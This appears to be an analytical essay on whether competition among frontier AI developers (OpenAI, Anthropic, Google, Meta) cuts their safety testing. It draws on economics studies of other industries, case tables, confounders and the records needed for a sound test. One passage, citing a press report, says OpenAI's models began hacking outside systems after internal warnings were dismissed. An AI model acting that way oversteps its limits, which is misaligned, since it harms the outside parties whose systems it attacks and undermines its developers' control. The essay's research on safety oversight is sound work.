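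Promising proteins may be harder to solve, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in quality. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity changed the result little. The best check comes from structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. Difficulty alone should lower their quality on promising proteins as much as it lowers other groups', but their quality fell by much less. Hill and Stein subtract this smaller drop and attribute the rest, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

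In a survey experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling them at random that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Although these answers describe intentions rather than behavior, they suggest that scientists can spend a third less time on a project without cutting their checks by a third, so a shorter testing period at an AI company need not mean an equal loss of safety. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

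Structures that turned out to have been in a race were hardly any worse than the rest, which the theory would not predict. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and often don't know which rivals exist. To get around this, the two economists compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the method implies that this difference lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. That is a surprisingly large effect for so small a difference, so human proteins may differ in some other way too. Hill and Stein's explanation is still plausible, and it would also apply to AI executives.

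### Inspectors who need their customers back

Private garages in New York State test whether cars pollute too much. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can do it by illegally passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

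Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, roughly one in every 80 to 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Bennett and colleagues had three good reasons to think that competition caused the leniency:

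- Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a city government or a university, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were other garages nearby.
- For cars built before 2001, the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes. Competition raised pass rates for these cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
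- Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switch garages, got no extra leniency.

In the second check, which matters for more than the question of cause, competition weakened only the test that was easy to cheat on, even though garages faced the same rivals whichever car they tested.

New garages reacted to competition more strongly than established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. New garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals, and the average garage had 1.6.

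Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* linked fiercer competition between car models to more cheating. Car buyers, like drivers taking an emissions test, get little personal benefit from cleaner exhaust.

### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether 35 large US airlines had more accidents after less profitable years between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. Using the previous year's margin matters because the expense of an accident would lower profit in the same year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would be a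 fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

This estimate is barely distinguishable from chance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That comparison also makes it unlikely that the link exists only because good managers produce both high profits and safe flights. The link was strongest for small airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

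Rose measured airlines' profits rather than the competition they faced. Competition can reduce profits, but she did not estimate that effect, and she drew no conclusion for or against deregulation. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and nine of the airlines in her sample later entered the interstate market. She found no increase in accident risk. This is a useful warning that competition need not lead to more accidents, even if it plausibly lowers profits and lower profits plausibly lead to accidents.

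A later study makes even the second step less certain. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the researcher, Madsen, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target and least likely when they were far above or below it. This is possibly because managers are most tempted to economize when a small saving would be enough to reach a goal. If AI companies behaved similarly, a developer about to take first place might hurry more than one that was far behind.

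### Banks with less to lose

In the United States, deposit insurance repays customers if a bank fails, and for decades its price did not depend on the bank's risk. Shareholders could therefore keep the profits from a successful gamble and leave much of the loss from a failed one to the insurer. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this system worked well for most of its fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s.

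He proposed that banks had been careful because their licenses were valuable. A bank protected from competition could expect years of comfortable profits, which it would lose if it failed. Suppose those profits are worth $50 million, and the bank can make a bet with an even chance of winning $40 million or going bankrupt. On average the bet gains $20 million and loses $25 million, so the bank declines. If competition reduces the future profits to $30 million, the average loss falls to $15 million and the bet becomes attractive. The insurer's obligation is the same in both cases, since it pays the depositors if the bet fails.

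Keeley tested the idea on large American bank holding companies, using the ratio of the market value of their assets to the book value as a proxy for the value of their licenses. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. The case for a causal link rests partly on this timing, because fixed-price insurance had existed all along and can't by itself explain why the trouble started when it did. This comparison is less convincing than the one between racing and non-racing biologists, because much else changed in the economy in those years, and later studies of the link between license values and risk had mixed results.

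The theory is also disputed. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks with lower profits become more afraid of failing and choose safer loans. Competition still makes banks in the model more likely to fail, because the lower profits add more risk than the safer loans remove. Competition can therefore make a company more dangerous even if it also makes the company more cautious.

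### English hospitals before and after 2006

English hospitals provide the best evidence that competition can make a service safer. Until 2006, family doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital. The government then required doctors to offer a choice of five hospitals, gave patients more information about waiting times and quality, and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals received more money if they attracted more patients, but they could not compete on price.

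*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) used records from 160 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. It compared hospitals that had many others nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the 2006 reform. Both groups experienced the same national changes, but only the first suddenly faced real competition. Before the reform, heart attack patients were more likely to die in areas with many hospitals than in areas with few, and afterwards they were less likely to.

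According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart attack survival became 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Spending did not rise detectably. The main reason to believe competition caused the improvement is that the government chose when competition would begin and hospitals could not move. However, city hospitals might have improved after 2006 for another reason, and the American evidence Gaynor and colleagues review is mixed. One study of the Los Angeles area found more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia where hospitals had more competitors.

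England had already tried hospital competition in the 1990s, with a worse result. Local health authorities then bought treatment for their residents, negotiated the prices and had very little information about quality. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, also looked at deaths after heart attacks and found that more competition appeared to go with worse care. Both reforms took place in the same health service, so comparing them is more informative than comparing, say, hospitals and garages. But the later reform changed prices, information and patient choice together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

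### What separates the cases

| Field | Can buyers see safety or quality, and do they want it? | Fixed price? | Does the first to finish take most of the reward? | Who bears the harm? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Visible, but being first also counts | No price | No, but being second is costly | Other scientists | More competition, lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Drivers want leniency | Yes | No | People who breathe the air | More competition, more leniency |
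| Airlines | Hard to see | Until deregulation | No | Passengers, crew and the airline | Lower profits, more accidents, but no rise after deregulation |
| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to look | Partly | No | Largely the insurer | Competition probably raised risk |
| Hospitals, 1990s | Hard to see | No | No | Patients | More competition, apparently more deaths |
| Hospitals from 2006 | Partly visible, and patients want it | Yes | No | Patients | More competition, fewer deaths |
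| Frontier AI | **Disputed** | No | **Disputed** | Customers for small failures, mostly outsiders for catastrophes | – |

New York's garages also had fixed prices, so fixed prices alone do not make competition safe. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers want, which is survival for patients and a passed inspection for drivers. Frontier developers set their own prices, and safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers can be expensive to run. Gaynor and colleagues point out that when firms set their own prices, theory does not predict whether competition will raise or lower quality.

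AI customers can see some types of safety failure more easily than others. A business soon notices small, frequent failures, as Trout argues, but it can't easily tell whether testers had enough time to check if the model would help someone make a biological weapon. System cards give customers some of this information, but the developer writes them and usually designs many of the tests. The developer can therefore influence the results more easily than a hospital can influence its death rate.

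AI customers may also not want some of the safeguards they can see. A biologist with a harmless question would rather use a model that answers it, much as a driver would rather use a lenient garage. But a bank or hospital may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data. The same developer could therefore face pressure to strengthen one safeguard and weaken another.

People also disagree about how much of the reward goes to the first AI company to reach a new level of ability. Anthropic overtook OpenAI after starting far behind, although it had told investors in 2023 that the leaders might soon be impossible to catch. The reward for being first may not have to be enormous to make people hurry, since scientists in structural biology hurry for a modest one. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose a race there receive 21% fewer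 citations, so they still get most of the usual reward.

There is much less dispute that outsiders would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the damage it causes, but the developer can't lose more than it owns. A dangerous model also can't be recalled once anyone can download it, whereas a bad protein structure can usually be repaired. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, though this has cost billions of dollars since 1971.

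Keeley's argument adds a reason for caution that does not depend on a company's place in the AI race. A developer with a valuable business has more to lose from a disaster than one close to bankruptcy. If that makes companies more cautious, Meta, which has a very profitable advertising business to protect, might be more careful than a smaller rival with a better model.

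## Competition against other explanations

In studies of structural biology and car inspections, researchers could compare people who were competing with people who did the same work without competing. They have no such comparison group for AI developers, and nearly every change in a company's safety effort has at least one plausible cause besides competition.

| Case | Company's position | Safety effort | Which changed first? | Strongest rival explanation |
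|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Others built similar models | Unchanged | Position | No sales to lose by waiting |
| Google, ethics dismissals, 2020–21 | No new rival | Less | Safety effort | Commercial plans for its own models |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | Well ahead | Months of testing | – | New abilities and product work |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, 2022 | Feared a rival's chatbot | Hurried launch, no known cut in tests | Position | Businesses already used the model |
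| Google, Bard, 2022–23 | ChatGPT threatened search | Less | Position | The public seemed to forgive errors |
| Meta, Responsible AI team, 2023 | Behind in chatbots | Probably less | Unclear | Company-wide savings |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023–24 | Lost its long lead | Less | Safety effort | The board crisis |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, May 2024 | Had recently lost first place | Rushed tests | Position | A new kind of test, with no earlier figure |
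| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Behind, then first | Late report | Position | A policy of reporting after the preview |
| Anthropic, Level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Behind | More | – | A more dangerous model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Rivals closer than in late 2024 | More time for METR | Position | The new European code |
| Meta, risk reviewers, 2025 | Fell further behind | Fewer people | Safety effort | Automation |
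| Anthropic, promise to pause, February 2026 | Gaining on OpenAI | Weaker promise | Position | Models neared the costly thresholds |
| Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 | Far behind, then catching up | Fuller report | Position | New laws |
| OpenAI, training pause, August 2026 | Had recently lost first place | More | Position | A dangerous model and a break-in |
| Anthropic, training delay, November 2026 | OpenAI had closed in | More | Position | Recent incidents and public anger |

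The releases of ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4o, between November 2022 and May 2024, fit the shrinking-lead claim best. In each case, a company hurried when a rival appeared or overtook it. With GPT-5, Muse Spark and the two training delays of 2026, all from August 2025 or later, a company did more on safety after losing ground. Competition didn't ease between the two periods, so something else probably changed around the middle of 2025.

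Some cases don't fit the pattern. Meta dismissed risk reviewers in October 2025, and OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in July 2026, just after losing first place. The pattern is also based on only seven cases, and it was found by sorting them afterwards, so it deserves less trust than one predicted in advance.

### More dangerous models

AI models became more dangerous over this period. In 2019 OpenAI worried about fake news, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had models that were exceptionally good at hacking. The increased danger is a good explanation for Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards, its restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause on Astra. But it can't explain why Google lowered its standards for Bard or why OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o, because greater danger is a reason to test for longer.

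The rising danger of new models may even have hidden part of the effect of competition. Suppose a developer tested its last model for six weeks and would have tested a more dangerous successor for ten if it had no rivals. If competition keeps the second test at six weeks, a before-and-after comparison shows no change, even though competition made the second test four weeks shorter than it would have been.

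Leaders can also look more careful than laggards because their models are more dangerous. Safety frameworks tie safeguards to a model's abilities, so the company with the most capable model usually has to add them first. Even if all four companies had identical policies, the leader would be paying for safeguards months before the company in fourth place needed any. A ranking by safeguards would then look similar to a ranking by capability, as the laggard claim predicts, even if no company had reacted to a rival.

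### Laws and government reviews

European and Californian rules both arrived in the second half of 2025, so they are a good candidate explanation for any changes in developers' behavior around then. *California SB 53* (2025), enacted on September 29, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

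OpenAI published GPT-4o's safety results weeks after releasing the model, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a delay would now be illegal for a model above the threshold, so publishing on time is weaker evidence of voluntary effort than it was before the law took effect.

SB 53 might also explain which harms Meta chose to work on. The law focuses on incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In 2025 Meta cut the staff who reviewed its apps for more ordinary harms, and in 2026 it published a long report on catastrophic ones. A company trying mainly to meet its legal duties might well make the same shift.

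However, law explains developers' safety reporting better than their safety testing. SB 53 sets no minimum for testing time, staff or spending. The European code recommends a minimum testing time, which may explain METR's longer access to GPT-5, but in April 2026 SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and if so, the law can't be the reason for them.

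Government review may also explain some release delays. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Google, for example, took part in the government's process before widening access to Gemini 4 Argon, so the process may account for some of that wait. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework behind the order. Without it, outsiders can hardly tell how much of a delay came from government review and how much from the company's own caution.

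The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which all four companies signed on September 29, 2026, came too late to explain anything in the table except Anthropic's training delay. Gan lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop their models, so it is a poor explanation for that delay.

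### Automated tests and rapid growth

OpenAI cited automation to explain its shorter tests, and Meta cited it when it dismissed reviewers. Automation fits Meta's case better, because the company announced its new review software months before the dismissals. It doesn't fit GPT-4o, because staff reportedly worked 20-hour days, so software evidently hadn't saved them much time. Automation improves gradually, so it should shorten tests gradually, but METR's tests didn't steadily shorten. METR spent six days testing o1-preview, three weeks testing GPT-5 (with access from four weeks before the release) and two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even when software saves time, a company still has to choose between running more tests and releasing the model earlier, and competition could influence that choice.

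Rapid growth can reduce safety's share of a company without anyone deciding to spend less on it. It also creates a shortage of chips, which may explain why OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, compares Anthropic's safety promises with its valuation. Anthropic had a binding commitment when investors valued it at $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and removed it at $380 billion. The dates are suggestive, but growth alone predicts the timing badly, because Anthropic kept the commitment through a 46-fold increase in value and removed it after the value had doubled again. Its valuation also rose so steadily that almost anything it did later, careful or careless, happened at a higher valuation.

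A related explanation, from Trout, is that a startup that loses money must keep growing to keep its investors, so its managers may see falling behind as a greater threat to the company's survival than a rare catastrophe. This could make young companies less careful whether they are ahead or behind. It can't explain why Google and Meta reduced some of their safety work while they were earning enormous sums from advertising.

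### Founders and customers

Founders' convictions differ between companies but change slowly, so they may well explain why Anthropic has received the best safety ratings both when it was behind and when it was nearly level. They explain much less well why one company tested two successive models for different lengths of time, unless some of its founders left between the two.

Strong convictions about AI can favor speed as well as caution. Trout points out that AI executives describe the stakes in existential terms. Someone who believes that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future has a reason to hurry beyond profit. The same belief could lead a founder both to spend more on safety and to race harder, which seems to describe Anthropic.

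Anthropic's founders will keep much of their control now that the company is public. According to its prospectus, a company organized by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. If the founders stay, outsiders can observe the same people in several competitive positions, which removes changes in leadership as a confounder.

Customers' demand for reliable products could explain why companies reduce invented answers and data leaks, though Trout notes that safety spending on these problems is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement. Customer demand can't explain OpenAI's pause on Astra, because no customer was using the model yet.

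Customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt their work. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic announced that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate tasks. Anthropic was narrowly ahead in OpenAI's own comparison that month, so the leader loosened its safeguards while OpenAI, which was behind, tightened its own.

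Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean weaker protection. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 1,000 times and the new ones intervene 150 times on the same questions. If 900 of the old interventions were false alarms, Anthropic could have removed 850 of them without letting through any dangerous requests. If only 700 were false alarms, the new safeguards let through at least 150 dangerous requests that the old ones stopped. Anthropic would have announced the same percentage reduction in both cases.

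### Going public

A company that is about to sell shares wants to show investors growth but also to avoid a scandal, so an offering can either increase or reduce safety effort. This explanation applies only to the cases from 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone eight days after announcing its confidential filing. Eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money, it delayed its training run. Both dates are consistent with the offering influencing Anthropic's timing more than competition with OpenAI did.

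Sam Altman has given safety as a reason for keeping OpenAI private for now. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as calling September 2026 "an ill-advised moment" for an offering, given everything happening with safety. But the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027, and that a top consideration was the offering by Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a financial reason to wait before Altman publicly cited safety. Basu writes that OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Those investors will want growth too.

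Google and Meta were public companies throughout these years, so they are a useful check on whether shareholders made developers careless. Google kept its chatbots from the public until ChatGPT appeared. If shareholders were the cause, Google should have been less careful with chatbots than OpenAI from the start.

### Reverse causation

Safety effort can also change a company's competitive position. At the recent pace of progress, a developer that holds back a finished model for six weeks gives up roughly 1.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index. In February 2025 and again in June 2026, less than one point separated the best model from its nearest rival. With a gap that small, a company could drop to second place just by waiting. Google and Anthropic probably both lost ground this way when they withheld chatbots in 2022.

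A reputation for safety can have the opposite effect, by attracting customers and staff. The State of AI, a small news site, describes Anthropic's warnings about existential risk as "product differentiation". Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists damage to Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors, so the company evidently considers reputation valuable. If safety wins customers, careful companies will tend to be ahead, even if being ahead does not cause companies to take more care.

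It is also possible that neither Anthropic's revenue nor its careful image caused the other. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. Such customers pay for reliability, so the decision to focus on them could have produced both the revenue and part of the image.

Dates help to separate cause from effect, but public release dates don't show which models a company had finished and not yet released. A researcher would need that information to test whether the company's position affected its caution.

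### Who tells the story

Much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to prefer one explanation. Former employees can naturally explain a rushed launch by pointing to competition, which is kinder than accusing former colleagues of not caring. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and soon left, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Coxon's account is more direct than anything the best-known former OpenAI employees said about rivals, but it is a general impression and doesn't describe a particular cut to safety work.

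Reporters depend on these sources, and a race makes a good story. Reporters also hear mostly about failures. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People rarely leak memos showing that managers heeded a warning and delayed a launch by a week, so press reports will overstate how often developers cut safety work relative to how often they delay launches.

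Companies accused of cutting safety have the opposite bias and tend to cite efficiency or a better structure. But they don't always deny the influence of competition. Citing it is convenient when they want a law that binds their rivals or want to explain why they can't stop alone. Anthropic has cited it for both purposes.

What a company says also depends on its audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably to reassure investors. Its public essays have the opposite purpose. Comparing the two is probably more informative than trusting either. SB 53 should make some statements more reliable because it bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

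Academic articles are not necessarily independent evidence either. Trout cites press reports about rushed tests and the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, so the article can't confirm those reports. The article recommends mandatory insurance and discloses that Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority. That supports the view that companies do too little, but the respondents weren't asked whether competition was the reason.

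### What four companies can show

Even with unbiased records, four companies would be too few for the usual statistical tests. Suppose one of them faces a rival's launch, and the launch has no effect on its safety effort. Its testing time will still vary for other reasons, and it has a 1 in 4 chance of showing the largest fall of the four. Scientists usually want that probability to be at most 1 in 20 before they reject chance as the explanation.

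Two separate shocks give stronger evidence than one. If each hits one company and that company shows the largest fall both times, the probability of this by chance is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. A third such shock would bring it to 1 in 64. These probabilities assume that the shocks are unrelated and that each of the four companies was equally likely to show the largest fall. Neither assumption is quite true here. A company already cutting costs, as Meta was in 2022, is more likely than the others to show a fall in any month.

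Having several measures to choose from makes a chance finding even more likely. Outsiders can look at staff, testing time, release delays and published research. If the shock had no effect, the affected company would have a one-in-four chance of showing the largest fall on any given measure. If the four measures also varied independently, its chance of showing the largest fall on at least one would be 1 − (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or 68%. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the data will therefore usually find one that appears to show an effect.

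A more careful method subtracts the change at a comparison company from the change at the affected one. This removes the effects of causes that influence both companies equally, such as better testing software. In the invented example below, one company overtakes another.

| | Testing before | Testing after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaken company | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | −4 weeks |
| Company that overtook it | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | +2 weeks |
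| Difference between the changes | | | **−6 weeks** |

The method estimates that testing time fell by six weeks, although the overtaken company cut only four. The other two weeks come from the company that moved ahead, which tested for longer because its lead gave it more time. That company was a poor comparison because the same event changed its position too. This problem is difficult to avoid, since whenever one AI company falls in the ranking, another rises.

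The error can also go the other way. If a new entrant frightened both companies into cutting four weeks, the difference between them would be zero, and the method would miss the effect. In Gan's model, competitors respond strongly to each other. When one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they give to such research from 50% to 35%, even though no rule has changed for them.

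Some questions about how much competition contributed may not have a single answer. In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories face a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common rule. Two forces cause the gap, the prize for being first and each laboratory's disregard for the risk to the others. The prize accounts for 91% of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the disregard first. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, not causal estimates. Still, the same difficulty arises with Superalignment, where the board crisis and the demand for chips may each have made the other more damaging.

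### Records that would allow a better test

The most useful records would cover every major release, including those that nobody complained about. For each model, researchers would need to know:

- when training ended, and the planned and actual release dates;
- when inside and outside testers got the final version, and which planned tests the company shortened or dropped;
- how many people and how much computing power went to safety, by a definition that stays the same from year to year;
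- what executives believed about their rivals at the time;
- who objected to the release, and what happened to the objection.

Planned testing dates are especially valuable evidence. If a company had scheduled eight weeks of tests and cut them to five in the week after a rival's launch, many gradual causes, such as automation or growth, would become much less plausible. Executives' beliefs also matter because companies often react to competition that they fear but that has not yet appeared, as OpenAI reportedly did before launching ChatGPT.

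With such records, researchers could compare legally required tests with voluntary ones at the same company. This would adapt a method from the study of New York's garages, which found that competition weakened only the tests that were easy to cheat on. If voluntary tests became shorter after a rival's launch and required ones didn't, the company's founders, its growth and the danger of the model would be unlikely explanations, because each affects both kinds of test.

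Researchers would also need many releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-week cut in testing time at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 16 releases made under competitive pressure and 16 made without it. For a one-week cut, they would need about 63 of each. These figures assume that testing time normally varies between models with a standard deviation of two weeks. Four companies that release several models a year could produce 32 releases fairly soon, but releases without competitive pressure are becoming rare.

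Few of these records will become public under present rules. Large developers will regularly send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Companies may remove trade secrets from the reports they publish. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers far more of the risks to shareholders than of the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public.

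The White House accord may offer a better opportunity, because outside auditors could record testing dates and staff numbers in the same way at every company. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signers agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, but a company could release these figures a year or two late, when they would no longer help its rivals much.
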